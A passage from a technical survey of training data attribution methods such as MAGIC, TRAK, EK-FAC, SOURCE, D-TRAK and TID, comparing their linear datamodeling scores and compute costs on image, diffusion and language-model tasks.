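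For T steps and k segments per level, the algorithm stores on the order of k log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. In the example, it stores about 64 states instead of 1,024 and runs training three times, including the original run. In practice, each metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training.

MAGIC needs a separate metagradient for every target. For a single CIFAR-10 target, it took 15 minutes on an A100 processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But most of their computation doesn't depend on the target, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 targets. At that rate, MAGIC would take more than ten days for 1,000 targets.

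### Smooth training

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same when the data weights change a little. Engstrom and Ilyas call training with this property metasmooth. Researchers can measure it by training three models, with the data weights changed by an equal step from one model to the next. If the output goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2, the derivative is steady, but if it goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 0.7, the derivative at the starting point predicts little about the effect of larger changes.

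Standard training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that its metagradients were often infinite or unhelpful. Adam is one cause because it divides by the square root of v, the running average of squared gradients. The derivative of this root is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 when v is 10⁻¹². Adding 10⁻⁶ under the root, as Ilyas and Engstrom did for one of their language models, reduces the derivative to about 500.

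Finding a smooth version of a training procedure can take work. A simpler option is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then the scores don't cover the data used in those steps. MAGIC is also of limited use on existing models, because an investigator would need the training data in its original order, code that repeats the run exactly, and a training procedure that happened to be smooth.

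### One model and no training noise

Ilyas and Engstrom use the same initialization, data order and all other random choices for the original and retrained models. This removes training noise, so the output depends only on the data weights. They call this setting single-model attribution.

Fixing the seed makes a large difference when few examples are removed. If each subset keeps 99 percent of the data, the earlier noise estimates for CIFAR-10 imply that even perfect predictions of the average output would correlate at only about 0.11 with single runs from new seeds. A much higher correlation is possible only if the retrained models share the original model's random choices.

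*MAGIC* reports a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 when a random 1 percent of the training data is removed, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. The methods predicted the losses on 50 test images. For the language test, the researchers fine-tuned a small set of parameters added to Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on about 300,000 instructions with answers. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 for 32 exam questions, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right scale, but those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by more than a factor of ten, so the researchers rescaled them for the plots.

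These results show that a trained network's response to small random removals can be almost exactly additive. Interactions between examples therefore can't explain the low scores of TRAK and EK-FAC on this test. The low scores must come from poor estimates of the derivative for this particular run. However, the test puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because averaging over several networks makes its scores better suited to predicting average outputs.

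MAGIC's high accuracy for removing 1 percent of the data doesn't carry over to removing a random half. The LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 percent, because the linear approximation gets worse farther from the full training set. MAGIC also misses the joint effect of duplicates, but this hardly lowers its score because a random removal of 1 percent includes both copies in only one of 10,000 subsets. Deliberately removing a cluster of similar images could produce much larger errors.

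The results also don't show how well MAGIC predicts average behavior over seeds. In principle, researchers could average its scores over many runs, and the average would be perfect if each run's predictions were. But the compute required grows with the number of runs.

### Many targets from a few replays

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic, Ilyas and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed to attribute many targets. Their method relies on differentiation being linear, which means that a backward calculation starting from the sum of two targets' gradients returns the sum of their score vectors. One replay can therefore compute the scores for any weighted combination of the targets.

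When there are fewer replays than targets, Chen and colleagues have to estimate the individual score vectors, so they approximate each one by the closest mixture of the measured combinations. Finding these mixtures takes one extra pass per replay, this time forward through training.

They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error of the scores, so targets with large scores count most. SPELL gives every target equal weight, which suits the LDS. They tested both methods on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories. The table gives results for 500 targets, with 1 percent of the data removed.

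| Method | Replays | Relative error of scores, CIFAR-10 | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With 100 replays, MAGE recovers the CIFAR-10 scores with a relative error of 16 percent, but its LDS is only 0.34. A few targets with large scores dominate the relative error, while the LDS weights all targets equally.

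SPELL does better than the alternatives, but the savings are modest. Even if the score vectors of 500 targets were orthogonal, the best 50 combinations would capture a tenth of their squared length, giving an LDS of about √0.1 = 0.32 times MAGIC's. SPELL reaches 0.37 times MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 times on TinyStories. Targets apparently depend on the training data in such different ways that a few replays can't replace a separate replay for each target.

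In the same experiments, MAGIC's own LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the researchers removed 5 percent of the data instead of 1 percent. On TinyStories it stayed above 0.99, so the range over which the linear approximation works depends heavily on the task.

### How the training recipe affects accuracy

Many unrolling methods use the formula for plain stochastic gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). They removed one example from a single step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

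| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the formula that matches the optimizer helps in every case, but the learning rate matters just as much. Each training step adds a linearization error that grows with the step size, and these errors accumulate until the end of training. MAGIC differentiates the actual optimizer, so it avoids a mismatch between formula and optimizer, but it still has the linearization error.

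In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on much longer runs than the 600-step CIFAR-10 run in the *MAGIC* paper. They trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored blocks of 512 tokens. For a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps, the vector a grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Even at 0.4 percent, it grows by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, more than the usual 32-bit numbers can hold. Nearly 45 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined.

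Limiting the length of a during the backward pass made all scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for the other. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, these values are indistinguishable from zero but clearly below MAGIC's earlier results.

The researchers then limited attribution to short windows of training. They started from a checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps and scored the blocks used in those steps. In a model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the window where the model began to solve the test problems. Plain gradient products from a single checkpoint had an LDS of at most 0.21 in the windows where the researchers tried them.

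Predictions were less reliable over longer windows. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. With 64 blocks per step it was 0.08, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 with 512 blocks. Smaller batches also meant more steps in most of these tests, so the effects of batch size and window length are hard to separate.

Smoothing could also prevent the model from learning. With nothing added under Adam's square root, the scores were not finite. With 10⁻⁶ added, they had an LDS of 0.96 in a short window. With 10⁻⁴, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 under the standard recipe.

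Rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over to runs with other seeds, where their rank correlation was at most 0.08. Scores that predict one run almost perfectly can therefore predict another poorly. If the correlation between runs is 0.05 and the differences between runs are independent, scores from one run have a correlation of about 0.22 with the average over all runs. Averaging scores from 19 runs would raise this to 0.71.

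Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples of arithmetic were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Their average score was close to zero, so adding up their scores would have given little indication that removing them would have such a large effect. But when Lee and colleagues removed all worked examples and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may explain part of the effect.

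## Surrogate and curvature methods compared on image tasks

MAGIC predicts almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, but it has to replay training separately for each target. Datamodels and TRAK do most of their computation once and can then score thousands of targets, as can influence functions that use EK-FAC. Park and colleagues compared several such methods on three image tasks when they introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. The times below are for one A100 GPU, and those for TRAK and datamodels include training the models.

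| Task | Method | Models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | TRAK | 5 | 3 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-2 | Datamodels | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-2 | TracIn | 100 | 100 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| CIFAR-10 | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
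| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.1445 |
| ImageNet | Influence functions | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |

TRAK has the highest LDS on all three tasks and takes less than a hundredth of the datamodels' time. On ImageNet, TRAK takes two days and datamodels take a year. Each network gives a datamodel only one number per target, so on CIFAR-10 the regression has to estimate 50,000 weights from 5,000 measurements. TRAK instead gets a gradient for every training image from every network.

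Datamodels outperform TRAK with enough retraining, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. In earlier results on CIFAR-10, datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks had a rank correlation of 0.32 with what appear to be the outputs of single runs, while TRAK with 100 models had an LDS of 0.413 against averages of five runs. Correcting both for training noise gives a rough comparison of about 0.67 for datamodels and 0.54 for TRAK, if the networks in the two studies were equally noisy. At half a minute per network, the datamodels would take about 500 times as long to compute as the TRAK scores.

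### Influence functions with better curvature

The low scores for influence functions are weak evidence against them. Park and colleagues used LiSSA with 5,000 iterations and took gradients only from the last layer, because including more layers made the solver diverge or run out of memory. On CIFAR-10 they also used only one model, compared with 20 for TRAK. When they limited TRAK to one model and the last layer, its LDS on the cat and dog images was only 0.006. They also tried Arnoldi iteration, which was much faster than LiSSA but didn't predict the outputs well either.

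*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* compares TRAK with EK-FAC influence functions and SOURCE, using the same number of models for each method. In one test, Bae, Lin and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on about 6,000 Fashion-MNIST images. They measured the LDS on 100 random halves of the data, with ten training runs per half.

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
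|---|---|---|
| Similarity in the last hidden layer | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

On this task, EK-FAC with a single model does better than TRAK with ten, and SOURCE does better still. Empirical influence computed from 512 retrained networks had an LDS of only 0.11, which shows how inefficient simple differences in means are with so few networks.

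However, the settings may have put TRAK at a disadvantage. Bae and colleagues projected the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, about two thirds of the number of training images. TRAK's scores become useless as the number of dimensions approaches the number of training images, so a smaller projection might have worked better.

TRAK also gains more from additional models. Its LDS more than tripled between one model and ten, while EK-FAC's rose by half. If TRAK's scores were as noisy here as on CIFAR-2, an ensemble of 100 models would bring its LDS to about 0.49 and, by the same reasoning, EK-FAC's to about 0.48. TRAK could therefore catch up with EK-FAC in a large ensemble, but not with SOURCE.

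The results for CIFAR-10 are less clear. SOURCE had the highest LDS with one model, but a competing method scored higher when Bae and colleagues averaged over ten models. TRAK may still outperform EK-FAC on convolutional networks, since EK-FAC's averaged scores had an LDS of only 0.25 on the ResNet-9 that Wang and colleagues used.

That lead would not extend to curvature methods in general, since ASTRA reached 0.6 in the same experiment. TRAK's 0.413 with 100 models would rise to only about 0.49 if Park and colleagues had averaged 20 runs per subset instead of five. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently, but it suggests TRAK's original lead over influence functions came largely from the weak solvers of the time.

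TRAK still has a practical advantage when there are many targets, because it stores compressed training gradients. Bae and colleagues note that the EK-FAC approach recomputes the training gradients for new targets. They suggest combining SOURCE with random projections to get the same benefit.

### Which layers supply the gradients

Methods that compare gradients usually give every layer the same weight, apart from any correction for curvature. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, tried learning a separate weight for each layer or other group of parameters. Their procedure needs no retrained models:

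1. Score the training examples for a set of targets with an existing method.
2. Treat the k highest-scoring examples for each target as if they were known to be influential.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the average of these k scores relative to the length of the whole score vector.
4. Rank the examples again with the new weights and repeat.

Dividing by the length of the score vector prevents the procedure from simply making all scores larger. Li and colleagues show that the resulting ratio acts as an estimate of signal to noise. They acknowledge that the weights can reinforce the mistakes of the method that supplied the first ranking.

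The weights were tested on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each trained on 50,000 ImageNet images. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The version of TracIn in this test is a plain product of gradients.

| Method | ResNet-18: equal weights | ResNet-18: learned weights | Transformer: equal weights | Transformer: learned weights |
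|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.167 |

TRAK is clearly ahead of TracIn with equal weights. When the weights are learned, TracIn has a slightly higher LDS on both networks, though the confidence intervals overlap. So part of TRAK's advantage over plain gradient products may come from its inverse matrix reducing the influence of uninformative layers, which a few dozen learned weights can also do.

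The learned weights also improved detection of mislabeled images. Li and colleagues mislabeled 10 percent of the training images, then ranked all the training images by each one's attribution score for itself. They report the probability that a mislabeled image ranks above a correctly labeled one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The learned weights raised this probability from 0.60 to 0.68 for TRAK on the ResNet-18 and from 0.80 to 0.83 on the transformer.

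### Unfinished and two-stage training

Bae and colleagues compared the methods on a network that had not converged by randomly relabeling 30 percent of their Fashion-MNIST images and training for only three epochs. EK-FAC influence functions had a lower LDS than TracIn, the reverse of the earlier result, while SOURCE still had the highest.

They also trained networks in two stages and attributed the final outputs to images from the first stage. In one experiment, the first stage used handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and the second used digits rotated by 30 degrees. In another, they trained a ResNet-50 on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on paintings. For TRAK and influence functions, they had to combine the data from both stages. SOURCE did better in both experiments. In these settings and those with unfinished training, its scores from one model were usually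 more accurate than the other methods' scores from ten.

Removal tests gave similar results. On both Fashion-MNIST and the rotated digits, removing the images with the highest SOURCE scores flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by TRAK, EK-FAC or TracIn. The advantage was larger on the rotated digits, where training had two stages.

### Removing the examples that TRAK selects

Park and colleagues repeated Ilyas and colleagues' search for small sets of CIFAR-10 images whose removal flips a prediction, using TRAK scores instead of datamodel weights. TRAK with 100 models found fragile predictions about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks. By the timings above, computing the TRAK scores takes less than two hours, compared with 17 days for the datamodels. Because the test removes at most a few hundred images from the full training set, it also shows that scores from networks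 trained on random halves of the set remain useful when almost all of it is kept.

Finding fragile predictions requires only the highest-ranked training images. This may be why TRAK can match datamodels on this task even though its scores agree only weakly with datamodel weights across all training images.

TRAK also did better than nearest neighbors in the removal test on CLIP. Removing the pairs chosen by TRAK lowered the similarity between image and caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for nearest neighbors, and removing those chosen by TracIn had no significant effect. Park and colleagues trained the CLIP models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, computed the TRAK scores from 100 models and retrained ten times after each removal.

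These changes are measured as fractions of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image-caption similarity across the dataset, so the drop of 0.36 is more than a third of the range that covers the middle 90% of pairs.

One target is a photograph of giraffes with a caption that does not mention giraffes. Its nearest neighbors all show giraffes, but the pairs with the highest TRAK scores have captions containing "a couple of animals", and their images don't necessarily show giraffes. The model apparently learned to match this image and caption partly from the wording of other captions. The experiment did not include EK-FAC or datamodels, so it establishes TRAK's advantage only over TracIn and selection by resemblance.

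TRAK can also replace datamodels in ModelDiff, a procedure by Harshay Shah and colleagues for comparing two training recipes. ModelDiff computes scores under both recipes, looks for groups of images on which the scores differ, and alters images to test the feature those groups suggest. Using datamodels, Shah and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without random cropping and flipping, and found that those trained with it relied on spider webs to recognize spiders. Park and colleagues found the same thing with TRAK in about a hundredth of the computing time.

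### Unlearning by datamodel matching

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training set, without retraining it from scratch. If attribution scores can predict the outputs of a retrained model, those predictions can serve as goals for a short round of further training. Kristian Georgiev and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024 under the name datamodel matching. It has two steps:

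1. Use attribution scores to predict what the model's outputs would be if it had trained without the examples to forget.
2. Fine-tune the existing model until its outputs match the predictions.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a logit of 3.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog". The scores of the images to forget add up to 0.8 for the cat logit and −0.1 for the dog logit. Subtracting these sums gives predicted logits of 2.2 and 2.6 after retraining without those images, so the fine-tuning should make the network classify the photograph as a dog. The same calculation on many other images gives the remaining targets for fine-tuning.

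Datamodel matching needs scores of the right scale, which a high LDS does not guarantee. Datamodel weights have roughly the right scale, but TRAK's scores would need rescaling against a few retrained models. The predictions can also be poor if the examples to forget are similar, such as when they all come from one person.

### Choosing an output for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. During training, noise is added to an image, and the network learns to predict either that noise or the original image, with the squared error of the prediction as the loss. A generated image has no correct label, so TRAK can't use the log odds it uses for classifiers. The loss also depends on the amount of noise and the particular noise drawn, so attribution methods average over many draws.

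Georgiev and colleagues were the first to adapt TRAK to the separate denoising steps, with Journey-TRAK (2023). Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues then tried different output functions in TRAK's formula. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the squared length of the network's prediction instead of the loss. This choice has no theoretical justification, since the squared length doesn't measure whether the prediction is right, but it gives better scores than the loss.

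D-TRAK may work better because its gradients are less noisy, as a one-dimensional example suggests. Let n be the true noise and F the network's prediction. The loss (n − F)² has gradient −2(n − F)∇F, and the squared length F² that D-TRAK uses has gradient 2F∇F. If n is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives −0.2∇F for the loss and 1.8∇F for the squared length, while a prediction of 1.1 gives 0.2∇F and 2.2∇F. Small errors that vary from draw to draw can therefore change the sign of the loss gradient, but they have little effect on the gradient of the squared length.

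The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), which Jinxu Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to measure how much the network's predictions, rather than its loss, would change. It also scales the gradients at each noise level to the same length. Li and colleagues compared the LDS of all these methods, with and without learned layer weights. They trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-2. For the other three datasets, they fine-tuned a small set of parameters added to the image generator Stable Diffusion. These datasets contain artworks, pictures in the style of the anime series *Naruto*, and synthetic Pokémon pictures. Each cell shows the LDS with equal weights, followed by the LDS with learned weights.

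| Method | CIFAR-2 | Artworks | *Naruto* | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.014 / 0.085 | 0.176 / 0.220 | 0.105 / 0.136 | 0.093 / 0.118 |
| Journey-TRAK | 0.060 / 0.084 | 0.116 / 0.160 | 0.134 / 0.146 | 0.080 / 0.092 |
| TRAK | 0.085 / 0.106 | 0.184 / 0.222 | 0.146 / 0.170 | 0.107 / 0.122 |
| D-TRAK | 0.102 / 0.122 | 0.227 / 0.252 | 0.168 / 0.179 | 0.339 / 0.351 |
| DAS | 0.127 / 0.138 | 0.305 / 0.316 | 0.187 / 0.204 | 0.336 / 0.361 |

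D-TRAK beats TRAK on every dataset, and on the Pokémon pictures its LDS is three times as high. DAS beats D-TRAK on the first three datasets and roughly matches it on the fourth. Journey-TRAK has a lower LDS than ordinary TRAK throughout, possibly because its design is better suited to attributing individual steps than whole images. The learned weights helped in every case, with the smallest gains for the best methods.

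Some parts of the network also give more informative gradients than others. Li and colleagues computed D-TRAK scores separately for 128 groups of parameters in a model fine-tuned on the artworks. The highest LDS came from blocks in the second half of the network, which enlarge a compressed image back to its full size.

Weights can also direct attribution toward one aspect of an image. The synthetic dataset contains 600 pictures, including 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. For a generated picture that combines all three, Li and colleagues counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training images matched each aspect. Without weights, 62 percent matched the style and 19 percent matched the subject. Weights trained to find subjects raised the subject share to 51 percent, even for subjects not used to train the weights. This test checks the scores against known sources,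 but it doesn't show that removing those images would change the subject.

### Curvature in diffusion models

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* describes K-FAC influence, a curvature-based alternative to D-TRAK. The method keeps the loss as the output and approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix layer by layer, so it does not need random projections. Researchers can thus try to improve attribution for diffusion models either by changing the output function, as D-TRAK does, or by approximating curvature better.

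Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, combined the two options and tested them separately. They start from the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more likely under the model. In a diffusion model, the network's prediction determines this function. They define the effect of a training image as the average squared change in the score function around the generated image when that training image is missing. After linearizing the network and taking a Newton step, they get

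E[(g(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ g(z))²]

where g(x) and g(z) are the gradients of the summed network output for the generated image x and the training image z, and G is the average product of such gradients with themselves. The average runs over noise levels and noise draws, and both images always receive the same noise. The method, called TID, approximates G with K-FAC and scales the gradients to equal length.

Liu and colleagues evaluated TID with a retraining test other than the LDS. The test relies on the fact that diffusion models trained on slightly different data produce nearly the same image from the same starting noise. They took a set of generated images, removed the top 2 percent of training images for each of them, all at once, then retrained and generated the images again. They repeated this with an equal number of random training images removed. The result is the probability that a generated image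 changes more after the chosen removal than after the random one, so 0.5 means no better than chance. The table gives averages over four measures of image similarity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Artworks | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance measured by CLIP | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| Resemblance measured by DINO | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
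| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

MUCS (2026) reverses the idea behind datamodel matching by using unlearning to produce attribution scores. It fine-tunes the model to forget the generated image, then measures which training images' losses changed. TID did better than MUCS on two of the datasets and worse on CIFAR-10, though the standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03 make the CIFAR-10 difference uncertain.

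On MS COCO, TID has a small advantage over choosing images by similarity. When Liu and colleagues measured the changes with CLIP alone, removing the images with the highest CLIP or DINO similarity worked slightly better than removing those chosen by TID.

The comparison has other limits. D-TRAK and DAS were designed for a different type of diffusion model, so Liu and colleagues had to adapt them. They also removed the images for all targets at once, so a generated image can change because of a removal meant for another one. The table does not include K-FAC influence, but Liu and colleagues tested some of its components on CIFAR-10 by changing one part of TID at a time.

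| Version of TID | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.835 |
| Squared length of the prediction as output | 0.814 |
| Loss as output | 0.757 |
| Different noise for each image | 0.758 |
| Gradients at their original length | 0.783 |
| Curvature matrix as in K-FAC influence | 0.792 |
| With residual and leverage terms | 0.838 |

Replacing the summed output with the loss worsened the result about twice as much as replacing the curvature matrix did. The squared length again did better than the loss, so D-TRAK's finding also holds with K-FAC curvature and in a removal test. Restoring the terms the Newton formula requires made almost no difference, much as restoring the leverage term made none for TRAK. The changes of 0.02 to 0.04 are close to the standard error of the standard version's result, so the order of the smaller effects is uncertain.

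TID has to process the training images again for every generated image. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the activations inside the diffusion model. TIDE turns each image into as few as 768 numbers and gives high scores to training images whose numbers are similar to the generated image's. Attribution then takes milliseconds, which is faster than generating the image and roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than TID. TIDE works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

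Because TID squares the estimated change, its scores are never negative. They can identify training images that affect a generated image, but they don't show whether two training images change it in the same direction. If removing one image would raise an output by 0.3 and removing another would lower it by 0.3, removing both would leave it unchanged in a linear model. But each squared score is 0.09, so adding them wrongly implies that removing both images has a larger effect than removing either one. TID is therefore better for finding influential images than for predicting outputs after training on new subsets.

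## Surrogate and curvature methods compared on language tasks

Most retraining tests on language use fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large body of text trains briefly on a smaller dataset. Experimenters can repeat fine-tuning hundreds of times, but they can rarely repeat the original training, called pretraining. The attribution scores therefore cover only the fine-tuning data, even when pretraining influenced an output more.

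### Classifying pairs of sentences

Park and colleagues compared TRAK, datamodels and influence functions on one language task. They fine-tuned BERT on 50,000 question-sentence pairs from QNLI, where the model judges whether the sentence answers the question. The table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of each method.

| Method | Models | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10 | 0.416 |
| Datamodels | 20,000 | 0.344 |
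| Influence functions | 1 | 0.114 |

Based on the running times given earlier for QNLI, ten TRAK models take about 11 hours on one A100 GPU, while 20,000 fine-tuning runs take about four months. The regression again has fewer measurements than weights.

As on the image tasks, the low score for influence functions is weak evidence against them, because it came from one model and only the last layer's gradients. TRAK's LDS was 0.416 with ten models and 0.589 with 100, which implies about 0.17 with one model by the rule for noisy scores. If both methods had used one model and the same layers, TRAK might well have scored lower than influence functions.

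One QNLI example pairs a question about the musical genre of the band Lindisfarne with a sentence that answers it. The training pair with the highest TRAK score for this example has a question about the genre of music featured at a nightclub called Junk, also with a sentence that answers it. The pair with the lowest score has a question about which genre Madonna started out in and a sentence describing how she began her career as a disco diva. QNLI labels this sentence as not answering the question, although many readers would say that it does. One would expect a training example with a doubtful label on a similar question to lower the model's confidence.

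*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* compares the methods on three classification tasks, using the same number of models for each method. The tasks are QNLI, SST-2 (judging whether a passage from a film review is positive) and RTE (judging whether one passage implies another). SOURCE had the highest LDS on all three tasks, with one model and with ten.

TRAK's projection dimension may have been too large for the small Fashion-MNIST training set. This problem does not apply to QNLI, where Bae and colleagues used 4,096 dimensions for about 51,200 training pairs, nearly the same setting as Park and colleagues. It may apply to RTE, where Bae and colleagues used 1,024 dimensions for only about 2,500 training pairs.

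The two QNLI experiments still differ in ways that make their scores hard to compare. Bae and colleagues trained with AdamW and kept a nonlinear layer, while Park and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent and removed that layer. SOURCE's lead therefore applies to models trained in the ordinary way, and we can't infer from it how SOURCE would do on the models where TRAK reached 0.416.

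Bae and colleagues also ran a removal test on RTE, where removing the training pairs with the highest SOURCE scores and retraining flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods. Some of the selected pairs are clearly related to the target. In one target, the model must decide whether a report on the death of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, implies that "Christopher Reeve had an accident". The correct answer is no. The training pair that SOURCE rates as most harmful has the same second sentence, but its first passage describes his riding accident, so the correct answer is yes. A model that learned to answer from the second sentence alone would get the target wrong.

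### GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles

A language model predicts every token of a text, whereas a classifier makes a single decision. The usual small test for language models is to fine-tune GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and measure its loss on articles it has not seen. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library and uses it to compare four methods on this task. The paper reports both the rank correlation and the ordinary correlation between each method's predictions and the outputs of retrained models.

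| Method | LDS (Spearman) | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The order follows how much each method approximates, from MAGIC, which computes an exact derivative, to TrackStar. TrackStar uses one model and compresses its gradients to 1,024 numbers per layer. GPT-2's 48 large linear layers have about 85 million weights in total, so the compression makes each gradient about 1,700 times smaller. SOURCE's LDS is 1.5 times that of EK-FAC, the same ratio as with one model on Fashion-MNIST.

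*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* reports a much higher LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on nominally the same task. This score is unlikely to be due to chance, since an earlier result for the same setup was 0.468. The table compares the two protocols.

| | Quirke and colleagues | Vary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models averaged for EK-FAC | Not stated | 10 |
| Retrained models | 400 | 8,000 (400 subsets, 20 runs each) |
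| Runs averaged per subset for the LDS | Apparently 1 | 5 |
| Share of the data in each subset | Not stated | Half |
| Target texts | 50 | 481 |
| Batch size in training | 64 | 8 |

Ensemble size could account for much of the gap. On Fashion-MNIST, EK-FAC's LDS was 0.45 with ten models and 0.30 with one. If Quirke and colleagues used one model and the drop were proportionally the same, 0.464 would become about 0.31. Given the noise that Vary and colleagues found on the task, measuring against one run per subset instead of five would lower this to about 0.27, which is close to 0.257. But fine-tuned models all start from the same checkpoint, so their scores may differ less than those of networks trained from scratch, and averaging may help less.

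Another difference is that MAGIC's retrained models must have shared the original run's random choices to reach a score of 0.983. If every retrained GPT-2 had used a new random seed, even perfect predictions of the average output would have had a correlation of only about 0.85 with the outputs of single runs on random halves of the data. Bergson's training code is consistent with shared random choices, because it can remove a text by setting the weight of its loss to zero while leaving the batches and their order unchanged.

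In such a test, the methods must predict how one particular run would have changed. SOURCE averages over possible batch orders, so it cannot capture effects that depend on the actual order, and part of the gap between 0.387 and 0.983 comes from this mismatch. Vary and colleagues also used the same 20 seeds for all subsets, but averaging over several seeds brings their LDS closer to a test of average behavior.

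Sampling error is too small to matter much. The 95 percent interval for EK-FAC in Quirke and colleagues' test is 0.257 plus or minus 0.015. However, that interval reflects only the choice of retrained models, and the 50 target texts could be harder than average. The larger batch size also changes the training, and its effect on EK-FAC is unknown.

The gap between the two correlations in Quirke and colleagues' results is also unusual. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.295 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.283, but they reported 0.257. That difference of 0.026 is more than four times the largest that Vary and colleagues saw in their tests. A few retrained models with extreme outputs could produce it, because extreme values affect the Pearson correlation more than the rank correlation.

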